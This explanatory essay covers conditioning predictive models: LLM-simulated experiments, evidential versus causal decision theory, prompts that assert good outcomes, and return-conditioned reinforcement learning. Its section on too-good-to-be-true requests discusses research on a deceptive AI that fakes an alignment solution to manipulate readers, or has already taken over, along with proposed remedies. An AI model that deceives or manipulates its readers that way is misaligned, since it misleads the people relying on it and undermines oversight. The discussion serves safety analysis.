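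A result that fails the test doesn't show that gender had no effect. The medical study used only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase may change the meaning a little, which would make the test too strict. Wording can also be evidence, since a patient who writes "maybe" and "sort of" may well differ from one who doesn't. Even an ideal predictor would therefore sometimes respond to a paraphrase.

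The objection affects some findings more than others. Random sensitivity to wording is unlikely to produce a smooth inverted U across 11 prices and 40 products, especially when only the price in the prompt changes. Gui and Toubia's comparison of blind and disclosed prompts is more vulnerable because it uses only one wording of each, although Kong and colleagues found a similar result with different wording, which supports it. Lin and colleagues' statements about immigration differ in subject and tone as well as in their conclusion. Two paraphrases of the same statement might also yield different proportions of Republicans, and that difference would be a fairer baseline than zero.

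Rewording a prompt can have large effects. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, had GPT-4.1 play a repeated game in which two players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Changing the wording and position of part of the prompt raised the number of cooperative choices from 0 to 37 out of 40. Nakajima also varied how likely the game was to continue after each round, and points out that this changes both the game and the text that describes it.

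### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Companies that sell simulated customers can check them most easily by comparing the simulated answers with those of real customers. But an effect is a difference between two answers, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on the difference between their errors. If a simulation overstates purchases by 10 points at each of two prices, it gets the effect of the price right. If it overstates them by 5 points at one price and understates them by 5 at the other, each answer is closer to the real one, but the estimated effect is off by 10 points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) makes the general point that small prediction errors can cause a large bias if they vary with the treatment.

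Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared language models' simulations with data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none. Three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic simulated each participant from a profile. The models' answers were off by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly worse than two standard regression methods fitted to human data. Their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the regressions.

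Choosing a prompt for its realism could make estimates of a message's effect less accurate. Li and Ji compared prompts using data from people who had seen no message, because a researcher with a new message would have only such data. The most realistic prompt, which included answers from similar people, increased the error in the estimated effect for 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. A prompt that asked the models to reason through a psychological theory reduced that error in 8 of the 9, but a researcher who looked only at realism would not consistently have picked it.

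Li and Ji trace part of the problem, separate from drift, to the link between belief and action. Among real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with taking action, at 0.11. Among the people simulated by the OpenAI model, the correlation was 0.39, and with some prompts it reached 0.75. The simulated people seem to have acted on their beliefs more than real people do, so a message that changed their beliefs would appear to change their behavior as well. Drawing the background before the treatment would not correct this error, which lies in how the simulated person responds.

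Nakajima's study shows how weak a realism check can be. Sixteen simulated players, each with a fixed one-sentence description, cooperated about as often as people do in three of four conditions and narrowly missed the human rate in the fourth. Making the game more likely to continue raised cooperation by an estimated 8 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a 17-point fall to a 33-point rise.

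The most encouraging evidence comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, who used models to predict 469 effects from 70 survey experiments. According to Nakajima, the predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but overstated their size. Gui and Toubia report a correlation of 0.85 for a 2024 version of this work and classify its design as blind. So a model can sometimes rank effects well even when the experiment is hidden from it. Survey treatments may also cause fewer problems than prices, because a price is usually evidence about the shop, while a paragraph that researchers wrote for a survey may be little evidence about the person who happens to read it.

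Data from real people can correct a simulation that gets the size of an effect wrong. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) analyzed past experiments by the website Upworthy and found that a model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on people. They then used human data to estimate how simulated answers relate to real ones, and the corrected estimate closed the gap.

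The correction relies on two assumptions. First, given the person's characteristics, the simulated answer must screen off the treatment from the human answer. Second, the relation between simulated and human answers must be the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. Past experiments can test the first assumption to some extent. For new kinds of treatment, where a simulation would save the most, Persson and colleagues conclude that researchers generally cannot verify the result without asking people.

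## Managing the news: choosing a prompt because it implies a good outcome

The researchers in those experiments tried to stop a treatment from changing the rest of the story, but other users want that kind of change. They write that an expert produced the answer, or that the project succeeded, because better text tends to follow such openings. Hubinger and colleagues did this when they put the name of a research center in front of their title. This technique can be sensible or a way of fooling oneself, depending on what the user does with the output. Decision theorists have long argued about a closely related question.

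### Lewis's charge

Lewis thought EDT gives the wrong advice in Newcomb's problem and similar cases. He complained that it has people manage the news, acting to get good news about things they can't control. Evidentialists see nothing wrong with caring about the news. Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, quotes Jeffrey's remark that preferring something as an act is no different from preferring it as a news item, "for you make the news".

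Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves it. Philosophers still disagree about the right choice there, and some theories recommend taking one box for reasons that have nothing to do with news. Functional decision theory, for example, evaluates a choice by what would happen if the person's decision procedure produced it. If the predictor's forecast depends on what that procedure would do, then a different choice would have meant a different forecast. Even if this theory is wrong, it recommends taking one box without valuing the choice as good news, so taking one box isn't enough to make someone an ostrich.

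Evidentialists also usually point out that they end up richer in Newcomb's problem. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis gave the causalist's usual reply, that the predictor rewards irrationality, but admitted with regret that an evidentialist need not accept it. If a predictor convincingly announces a large reward for some choice, the announcement makes that choice rational by EDT's standard. Evidentialists therefore can't expect a reward for being irrational, and Lewis called the argument a standoff.

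A better test would be a case in which following EDT makes nobody any richer.

### Paying for a red light

In Isaacs and Levinstein's case, kidnappers toss a fair coin without showing John the result. If it lands heads, they will release him unharmed; if tails, they will torture him. He first spends two rounds in a cell with a lamp. After tails, the lamp has a 90% chance of flashing red in each round and a 10% chance of flashing green. After heads, the chances are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the lamp so that it flashes red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees red and doesn't know which round it is.

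Paying can't change the coin, but EDT still recommends it. We can see why by imagining 1,000 people in John's position, 500 for each side of the coin, and counting the red flashes over both rounds.

| | Red flashes after tails | Red flashes after heads | Share after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Everybody pays on red | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

If nobody pays, 450 people in the tails group and 50 in the heads group see red in each round. Suppose instead that everybody pays. Of the 450 in the tails group who saw red in the first round, 405 would have seen it again anyway, so rigging the lamp adds 45 red flashes. Of the 50 in the heads group, 5 would have seen it again, so rigging adds 45 there too. Because the extra flashes are equally common after heads and tails, a second red flash is less bad news than it would be if nobody paid.

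Someone who sees red and pays should therefore put the probability of torture at 86.7%, compared with 90% for someone who sees red and doesn't pay. Even if John ends up paying twice, EDT recommends paying as long as he would give more than about $60 to avoid torture. But the kidnappers torture 500 of the thousand whether or not people pay, so the payers' money buys extra red flashes and doesn't make them any safer.

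Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns customers of a migraine the day before and, for an extra fee, also sends false warnings at random. Paying the fee makes each warning less alarming but doesn't prevent any migraines. EDT doesn't recommend paying it, because the risk of a migraine is the same either way. But a customer who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that they had paid the fee. John's memory loss gives him a reason to pay now, because paying now is evidence that he also paid in an earlier round.

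The tickle defense doesn't help. The share in the table depends on what John actually does when he sees red, so no feeling he notices beforehand can screen off his choice from that share.

A few philosophers would dispute the numbers because they think seeing red tells John only that he sees red at least once during his captivity. The probability of torture is then about 84% whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this objection by adding a second coin, which makes one of the two flashes bright and the other dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. Their 86.7% figure is for that version.

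An evidentialist could instead have John judge his whole policy from the standpoint he had before any lamp flashed. The probability of torture was then 50% whether he planned to pay or not, so he should keep his money. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) calls this approach updateless, because it evaluates policies without using what the person has learned since. DiGiovanni prefers ordinary updating, even though it can lead a person to accept two bets that together guarantee a loss. Someone who can make a binding commitment in advance should commit not to take both bets, but otherwise they should use what they now know. DiGiovanni sees no reason for them to give weight to a coin toss outcome that didn't happen. By the same reasoning, John should commit beforehand not to pay, but should pay if he finds himself in the cell without having committed.

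Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed objects to calling EDT ostrich-like. He would use that term for a theory that told people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic, and EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they care more about John's dollar than about the term.

The updateless answer seems the best of these, but many people like EDT because it lets them act on all their evidence, and the updateless version tells John to set some of his aside. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) presents another case where EDT predictably does worse than CDT, but cautions that for almost any two theories, somebody can find a case in which one of them does worse. The loss of a dollar or two therefore doesn't settle much. The objection to ordinary EDT is that John pays to make a signal less informative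 and then takes comfort from that signal.

### What a prompt causes and what it asserts

A user can choose a prompt because it implies a good outcome. Sending a prompt also causes the output. If one prompt leads to better text than another, the prompt caused the difference, and the user can confirm this by running both several times. EDT and CDT therefore recommend the same prompt, as long as the user only wants the text.

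Writing "A panel of experts has checked the following answer" in a prompt doesn't cause any experts to check the answer. It changes only what the model infers about the document, and so what the model writes next. Someone who uses the sentence because it improves the writing is managing the news only if they then trust the answer more because of the supposed panel.

Few people would make such a crude version of this mistake, but they might make a subtler one, depending on what they want the text for.

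Suppose a user wants a proof and has a program that checks proofs. The model's attempts pass 2% of the time with a plain opening and 6% of the time with an opening that names a famous mathematician as the author. The user should name the mathematician, because this cuts the expected number of attempts to a third and the false opening does no harm. Once a sound checker accepts a proof, the theorem holds whoever wrote it. The same reasoning applies to factoring a large number, since anyone can check the factors by multiplying them.

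Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only outputs of this kind but doubted that it would help much. People don't know how to formally verify most of what they would want from a powerful AI. The checker may also have weaknesses, especially if a person then reads the output. And a program can pass every test its user wrote but still do something untested that the user would hate.

Suppose a school wants to know whether a method of teaching fractions works, and it treats the model's text as testimony. Given an open-ended prompt, the model writes a favorable report for 80% of the methods that work and 30% of those that don't. If the school starts out 50% confident that the method works, a favorable report should raise its confidence to 73%. But if the prompt is "The new method was a triumph. Describe the results", the model might write a favorable report 99% of the time whether or not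 the method works. The report should then leave the school's confidence at 50%.

This prompt works like John's rigged lamp, which flashes red however the coin lands. Weaker hints remove some of the report's value as evidence. If mentioning a prize-winning study in the prompt raises the two rates to 95% and 80%, a favorable report should raise our confidence by only four percentage points. The report may well be more detailed and better written than the one from the open question, which makes it easier to overrate.

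A forecast of an action's effect can go wrong in the same way as the smoking forecast in the lesion world. Suppose thriving restaurants buy champagne for the staff more often than struggling ones, and are also more likely to survive the next year, whether or not they buy it. A prompt in which the owner buys champagne will then lead to a more optimistic forecast, but buying it won't improve a real restaurant's chances of surviving.

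Choosing between prompts adds a danger. If the owner tries fifty possible actions and picks the one with the rosiest forecast, the top of the list will probably be full of things that only successful restaurants do, such as opening a second branch or closing for the whole of August. The search favors actions that are good news, whether or not they also help. (Conditioning an agent on having earned a high reward raises a similar problem.)

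In the proof case, the user can therefore choose whichever opening gives the best results. But in the school and restaurant cases, choosing an opening for that reason makes the results less informative, or informative about the wrong thing.

### Who writes exceptional work

The most tempting good news to put in a prompt is that the text is excellent. What a model infers from this depends on who tends to write excellent texts.

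Suppose AI systems write 1% of all texts, and 5% of their texts are exceptional, compared with 0.01% of the texts people write. In a million texts, AI systems write 10,000, of which 500 are exceptional, and people write 990,000, of which 99 are exceptional. The probability that an exceptional text has an AI author is 500/599, or about 83%. A user who asked for exceptional work hoping to hear from a brilliant person would usually get a prediction of what an AI would write.

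More modest requests have a much smaller effect. The other two rows below use invented rates for lower standards.

| Standard in the prompt | Share of AI texts | Share of human texts | AI texts per million | Human texts per million | Chance of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 60% | 20% | 6,000 | 198,000 | 3% |
| Very good | 20% | 1% | 2,000 | 9,900 | 17% |
| Exceptional | 5% | 0.01% | 500 | 99 | 83% |

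Both the AI and human texts become rarer down the table, but the human ones do so much faster. The result also depends on how much AI systems write. If their share of all texts rose from 1% to 10% and nothing else changed, the last figure would be 98%.

Hubinger and colleagues use chess as an example. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptionally strong human players. By 2022, a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Programs had become both better and more common, so a request for a very strong game now implied a different author. Hubinger and colleagues expected the same change to happen with writing.

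They also give an example from text-davinci-002. Asked to continue an article titled "The future of AI", the model wrote several bland paragraphs and then added that an AI writer was the author. When they asked for the author's name at the top of the article instead, it gave "Sophia". Perhaps the model predicted an AI author because its own paragraphs resembled AI writing. But this is thin evidence from a single article. The question about the author may be more common late in AI-written articles, and tuning may have trained the model to call itself an AI.

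Whether it matters that the author is an AI again depends on how the text is used. A proof that passes the check is equally good whether a machine or a person wrote it. But testimony is only as trustworthy as its source, and a user who thinks they are reading a prediction of what an honest expert would say may be wrong about the source.

### Requests that are too good to be true

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a user who conditions the model on a full solution to the alignment problem appearing within a year. People are unlikely to find one that fast, so the model has to compare unlikely explanations, including that a deceptive AI wrote a fake solution to manipulate its readers. If the model assigns that explanation the most probability, the user will read its best guess at what such an AI would write.

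This can be dangerous even if the model isn't very capable. Hubinger and colleagues ask us to imagine a human researcher trying their best to write exactly what a malicious superintelligence would write. Nobody should take that person's advice, even though they are only human. The danger also exists when the training text contains no such AI, as long as the model gives the possibility some probability, which the request then raises.

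*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub, 2022) shows that the size of the increase follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the event in the prompt would happen naturally with probability x, but a deceptive AI would make sure it happened. Observing the event then multiplies the odds that such an AI is at work by 1/x. If the model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that one is at work, observing an event with a natural probability of 1% raises this to about 9%, and observing one with a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 raises it to about 91%.

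The calculation assumes an AI that knows what users will ask for, wants to influence them, and is powerful enough to arrange the event. It also assumes that the model is a very good predictor whose predictions take such explanations into account. Nobody has shown that a real model makes this kind of inference from a prompt, and tuned assistants may be less prone to it because their training has largely settled who is speaking. But the same calculation applies to any cause that would make an unlikely event likely, and most such causes are more ordinary. If a prompt states that every nurse in a modern hospital wrote the day's notes by hand, a good predictor should treat a computer failure as a likely explanation. It would then produce a scene about a cyberattack, though the user may only have wanted a scene without screens.

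The same thing can happen to a careful user. A model's forecast can affect what it forecasts. For example, if people trust a prediction that a share price will fall, they sell, and the price falls. To keep this feedback out of a prediction, a user might stipulate that the researchers in the story never consult a predictive model. Adam Jermyn and the other members of Hubinger's team point out that people rarely ignore a powerful tool, so a world in which they all do needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that a deceptive AI has already taken over, so the stipulation would make a takeover more likely in the story.

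Hubinger and colleagues suggest giving the researchers an innocent reason to ignore the model. In the prompt, the researchers promise to look at the model's output only if a random number comes up a certain way, and it doesn't. The promise is believable, and nobody can control a truly random number. But the model's only evidence that the number was random is a report, and it might infer that something had tampered with the generator. The other predictors in that world would also still exist, so Hubinger and colleagues doubt this is enough.

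### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is to stipulate only what could plausibly happen. james.lucassen and evhub advise planning in detail but putting only the broadest sufficient condition into the prompt. In a comment on their post, Jermyn proposed choosing at random among several specific conditions, so that a manipulative AI couldn't know which one to fake. james.lucassen replied with an example in which four events can't occur together, each has a natural probability of 1/8, and the AI has to guess which one the user will pick. It guesses right a quarter of the time, so the odds of manipulation double. They also double if the user stipulates only that one of the four events happened, which has a natural probability of 1/2, so picking at random does no better than asking for less detail.

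The two also give a probability below which a condition is never worth using. This limit is the model's prior odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that the user would succeed by some other method. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and another method that works 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), the limit is 0.4%. At that point the chance of a manipulated answer is 20%, the same as the other method's chance of failure. The rule depends on accurate estimates, and the user may not know the model's prior.

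A user can also stipulate events that make powerful AI less likely, such as a shortage of computer chips, a collapse in funding or even a nuclear war. But each of these is itself improbable, and the model may assign it a lower probability than the user does. If the model assigns some probability to a deceptive AI already existing, stipulating future events can't reduce that probability, because such an AI could have faked the news of them. Training a model only on older text would lower this starting probability, but would leave the model with less to learn from and no information about recent events.

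Adding corroborating observations to a prompt helps rule out accidents and jokes, but it can also make a competent liar a more likely source of the text. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding signed statements from researchers who vouch for a textbook, to rule out a joke. Suppose half of all genuine textbooks would have such statements and only 1% of joke ones would. The statements then multiply the odds of a genuine textbook over a joke by fifty. But an AI that wanted to fool the reader would supply them every time, so they also double the odds of a deceptive AI over a genuine textbook. Four such observations, if independent, would multiply those odds by sixteen.

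Too much corroboration may also look artificial. If the observations are unlikely enough, the model may correctly infer that somebody wrote them as a prompt and continue by writing more of it. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as an ordinary fault that developers will have to fix anyway, because a model with this fault is of little use.

The remaining option is to ask for less in each prompt. A user could divide a hard problem into pieces that a person might plausibly solve and run a separate prompt for each. The user can't simply put the results into a new prompt as established facts, because a year's research is even harder to explain if it appears overnight. This rules out long chains of work in which each step builds on the last. Running many prompts also gives the model more chances to predict a deceptive author. If each run carries an independent 1% risk, the user should expect about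 one such author per hundred runs.

Hubinger and colleagues think there is never a good reason to ask for more than the model can deliver, because such a request makes the model more likely to predict text from a strange author without improving the work. They suggest writing a series of prompts with increasingly ambitious conditions and stopping when the output no longer gets better. This requires the user to judge the output, which is easy for a proof that software can check and very hard for a purported solution to alignment.

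## Predictors that choose actions: luck and self-generated evidence

In the cases so far, a person read a model's output and then decided what to do. In some systems, a program instead carries out whichever action the model predicts. This allows two further mistakes. If the model is conditioned on success, it may copy people who were only lucky. If its input includes its own earlier actions, it may treat them as if someone with more information had chosen them.

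### Prompting with a score

Besides tuning language models, reinforcement learning can train a system to play games or control a robot, with a numerical reward for each step. In the offline version, the system can't practice and has to learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes in which somebody else acted, perhaps badly. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) treated this as a prediction problem. They wrote out each episode as a sequence, with the return-to-go (the sum of all rewards from that point to the end) and the current state before each action. They then trained a GPT-style network to predict the actions.

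To use the network, a person specifies the return they want. The network predicts the action that accompanied such a return in the recordings, and a program carries it out. The program then subtracts the reward it received from the requested return, adds the new state to the input and has the network predict the next action. Chen and colleagues compare the requested return to a prompt. It works much like an opening that credits an essay to an expert.

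Asking for a high return can produce better behavior than the recordings contain. In one example, the recordings are random walks through a network of points, and each step lowers the return by 1 until the walker reaches a goal. Few of the walks are efficient, but from most points some happen to reach the goal quickly. When Chen and colleagues asked for the highest possible return, the network picked the steps those walks had taken and found the shortest paths. In nine tests with simulated walking robots, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, compared with 46.4 for plain imitation of the recordings and 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading method at the time.

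In tasks like these, taking the same action in the same state always has the same or nearly the same result, so a high return is good evidence that the actions were good.

### Copying the lucky gamblers

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows what happens when results depend on chance. Its simplest task has three actions. Two are gambles with even odds: the large one wins 5 or loses 15, and the small one wins 1 or loses 6. The safe action always wins 1. The actions in the recorded episodes were chosen at random, so 600 episodes would divide as follows.

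| | Return −15 | Return −6 | Return 1 | Return 5 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −5 |
| Small gamble | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Safe action | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 1 |

Every episode with a return of 5 contains the large gamble, so when a user asks for 5, the predictor always takes that gamble and loses 5 on average. A third of the episodes with a return of 1 contain the small gamble, so when a user asks for 1, the predictor takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17. No request yields an average return of 1, which the safe action guarantees. More recordings would not help because the proportions would stay the same.

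This is a different error from the one that causal decision theorists attribute to EDT. Both theories compare the rows of the table: given an action, what return should one expect? The actions in the recordings were random, so conditioning and intervening give the same averages, and both theories recommend the safe action. A return-conditioned predictor reads down a column instead. Given a return, it works out which action probably came before it. By Bayes' rule,

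P(A | R) = P(A) × P(R | A) / P(R)

where A is the action and R the return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive a formula of this form. An action scores well if people often took it and it often led to exactly the requested return. What it leads to the rest of the time doesn't enter into the calculation.

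The large gamble never loses in the column for a return of 5. A user who requests that return selects for the gambler's luck as well as the gambler's choice, but only the choice carries over to the next game. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a perfectly trained predictor, a system can reliably reach a requested result if and only if conditioning on that result does not change the probabilities of the environment's responses to each action.

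A language model can make the same mistake in prose. Suppose a prompt states that a man with only $10 became a millionaire within a week, and the model has to fill in what he did on Monday. A good predictor will probably predict that he bought a lottery ticket. This is a sensible guess about how he got rich, but a program that acted on such guesses with its owner's money would lose nearly all of it.

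### Taking chance out of the request

Paster and colleagues solve this by requesting an average return that chance does not affect. In their method, ESPER, one network sorts the recorded episodes into groups, while a second network tries to predict the environment's next state using the group as a clue. Training changes the groups to make these predictions worse, until the group carries no information about luck. Putting every episode into one group would achieve that too, so training also rewards groups that help predict the player's actions. ESPER then estimates each group's average return and trains a predictor like Decision Transformer with these averages in place of the episodes' actual returns.

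In the gambling task, the groups could be the three actions, with averages of −5, −2.5 and 1. A request for 1 then matches only the safe action.

Paster and colleagues also tested two games. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20% chance of leaving the rightmost column unguarded, and some recordings came from a player who always played there. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the player wins by making a tile worth 128, and new tiles arrive at random. The table gives each method's best average score, out of a maximum of 1.

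| Task | Conditioning on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

(The paper's text gives a much lower figure for return conditioning in Connect Four, at most 0.2, but ESPER does better by either figure.) In 2048, return conditioning did no better with all five million recorded steps than with 5% of them. However, ESPER needs a fairly accurate model of how the environment behaves, and its first stage, which trains two networks against each other, can be sensitive to the training settings.

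*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) starts from a similar case. One action leads to a reward of 100 with a probability of 1%, and another always earns 10. A request for 100 selects the first action, which earns an average of 1. The paper's method, named after the Stoic distinction between what people can and cannot control, uses a network to summarize the rest of each episode and then predicts actions from the summary, z. The summary may contain information about the player's later actions, but given the history and the current action, z must provide no further information about the next reward or the next state. This constraint is meant to keep information about luck out of z.

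To act, the system draws many possible summaries, estimates the average return that goes with each, and uses the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that the system's actual average return will match its estimate if the screening-off condition holds exactly, the networks are perfectly trained, and the environment responds to actions as it did in the recordings.

Yang and colleagues tested their method, Dichotomy of Control, on a machine with two levers. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had used the same machine to show that choosing a different target doesn't always help. Suppose the good lever wins 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, but the people in the recordings pulled the good lever only 10% of the time. In 1,000 pulls, the good lever wins on 90 of its 100 pulls and the bad lever on 90 of its 900, so half of all wins come from each lever. A predictor asked for a win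 therefore picks each lever half the time and wins 50% of the time. Asking for a loss would be even worse, and there is no other result to ask for. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible score, which is 90% in this example, on every version of the machine that Yang and colleagues tried.

In another test, a player crossed a frozen lake and sometimes slipped sideways. The methods performed similarly when the recordings came from a fairly good player. But when most of the recorded moves were random, return conditioning did little better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. This fits the luck explanation, since a bad player who gets across has usually been lucky.

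Yang and colleagues object that ESPER ignores randomness in the rewards themselves, and that two very different ways of playing can have the same average return, so requesting that average may produce a mix of the two. *ACT*, by Gao, Wu and colleagues, labels each recorded action with its estimated advantage, which is how much more it earns on average than the player usually earns from that state. The predictor is then asked for a large advantage. This brings back the step-by-step estimates of value that Decision Transformer was supposed to make unnecessary. Some such estimate seems hard to avoid, because a good choice depends on what an action earns on average, which a record of successes alone doesn't show.

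### When it is safe to ask for success

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give conditions under which a plain request for a high return works. Suppose each action has its usual result with a probability of at least 1 − ε, a share α of the recorded episodes reached the requested return, and an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. If the program also lowers the request by each reward it receives, the average return falls short of the request by at most

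ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If nothing is random except possibly the starting state, ε and the shortfall are both zero. The system then acts optimally if the user requests the best possible return from each starting state and the recordings include episodes that achieved it.

A little randomness is tolerable only if the requested return is common in the recordings, because a very rare success is more likely to be due to a very rare accident. With ten steps and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10 if a tenth of the episodes reached the requested return. If only one episode in a thousand did, the limit is about 100 points, which is no guarantee because the shortfall can't exceed 10. For example, if one action always earns 0.99 and another earns 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, a request for 1 selects the second action every time, while a request for 0.99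 selects the first. For a similar reason, Hubinger and colleagues advise against asking a language model for more than it can deliver.

Even without randomness, the recordings may contain too few successes to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task of H steps that requires on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes, or ten billion for 20 steps, because a whole episode has to go well before the predictor can copy it. Methods that estimate the value of each step can combine the good opening of one episode with the good ending of another, but return conditioning generally can't. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same limitation.

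All these results also assume that the recordings show what each action does. This assumption may be false if the people acting in the recordings knew something that the recordings leave out.

### The prize and the frog

In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues describe a game with two boxes. One contains a prize worth 1 and the other a frog worth −1, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert learns where the prize is and opens that box. A predictor then trains on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

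This predictor works well when it only observes the expert. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it correctly becomes certain that the prize is there.

Now let the predictor play, without telling it where the prize is. It still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the program draws one at random, say box 1. The record now shows somebody opening box 1, and in every recording that began this way, box 1 held the prize. The predictor therefore calculates

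P(prize | box 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

The first number in each product is the probability that the prize is in box 1 or box 2, given the choice. An intervention leaves these probabilities at their original values:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

The same calculations apply to box 2, so the predictor assigns probability 1 to a prize whichever box it draws. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The prize's location is a confounder because it determined both which box the expert opened and what the expert found, but it had no influence on the predictor's random draw.

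The delusion affects the decision whether to play, but not the choice between the boxes, since both look equally good. If opening a box costs 0.5, the predictor predicts a gain of 0.5 per game but will lose 0.5 on average. ESPER's averages would not help, because every recorded episode ended with a prize, so the average return is 1 for either box.

As with the drink sales, nobody could detect the mistake from the recordings alone. They would look the same if somebody had put the prize into whichever box the expert chose, and in that case drawing box 1 really would guarantee a prize.

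An evidentialist could again ask for a fuller description, in this case that somebody who knew nothing opened box 1 at random. But nobody in the recordings fits that description, so a predictor trained on them has had no chance to learn what follows from it.

### Repeating an action because one has taken it

Over a series of choices, the delusion can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a machine with five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator doesn't know which lever is best.

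Suppose the imitator pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. This failure is three times as likely if lever 3 is bad as if it is the best. But an expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it is the best as if it is bad. A predictor that counts both the pull and the failure as evidence doubles the odds on lever 3 relative to each of the others, so its probability of being the best rises from 20% to 33%. If the predictor treats the pull as an intervention and counts only the failure, the probability falls to about 8%. After ten straight failures with lever 3, the first predictor would assign a 99.6% probability to lever 3 being the best.

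Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for twenty rounds. With conditioning, two of the three runs settled on a wrong lever. With interventions, all three runs tried several levers and then pulled the best one in at least four of the last five rounds.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses a related problem in self-driving cars. When a human driver brakes for something like a pedestrian in the road, an indicator light on the dashboard turns on, and the driver is usually still braking a moment later. A network that learns from dashboard images may therefore learn to brake whenever the light is on. When the network drives, its own braking turns on the light, which leads it to keep braking even if nothing is in the road.

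Language models have shown similar habits. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a history of random choices among ten buttons, with the last choice repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, so this habit, at least, was weaker in the larger model. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training models to imitate text, and found that reinforcement learning made the models explore more.

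*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports a game with two equally good options. Human players chose the first option 49% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 18 points between players. Gemini 2.5, sampled with little randomness, averaged 61% with a standard deviation of 44 points, so many runs must have stayed almost entirely with one option. Early wins, which are real evidence, account for some of this persistence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the model's own choices.

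### An expert who corrects what never happened

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to train the learner differently. At each step, the learner predicts what the expert would do, samples an action from that prediction and takes it. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals what they would have done at that point. The learner's penalty depends on how much probability it gave to the expert's action, regardless of which action it took. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because the expert's action never takes place. For its predictions about the environment, the learner receives factual teaching, based on what actually happens.

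In the box game, the learner finds a frog half the time, so it learns to predict a prize with probability 1/2. If a second round uses the same arrangement, the expert's corrections teach the learner to switch boxes after finding a frog. They also teach it that its own first choice was not evidence of where the prize was.

The method requires an expert who is available throughout training, and recordings of an expert can't substitute. If a recording begins with the expert opening box 2 but the learner draws box 1, the rest of the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording may begin with box 1, but it probably comes from a game in which the prize was somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem would remain even if the recordings contained every possible sequence of events, and in 2021 they considered it unsolved.

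The text that language models learn from consists largely of such recordings. Conversation adds a complication, because the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. Either party could write any given word, so a network would have to learn how to treat each word in both roles. For a sequence of three symbols that each take two values, distinguishing the two roles raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64.

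### Choosing a goal is an action too

Ortega and colleagues say their argument also applies to Decision Transformer and similar systems. Choosing which return to request is itself an action, and a predictor that treats this choice as an observation will make false inferences about the hidden facts.

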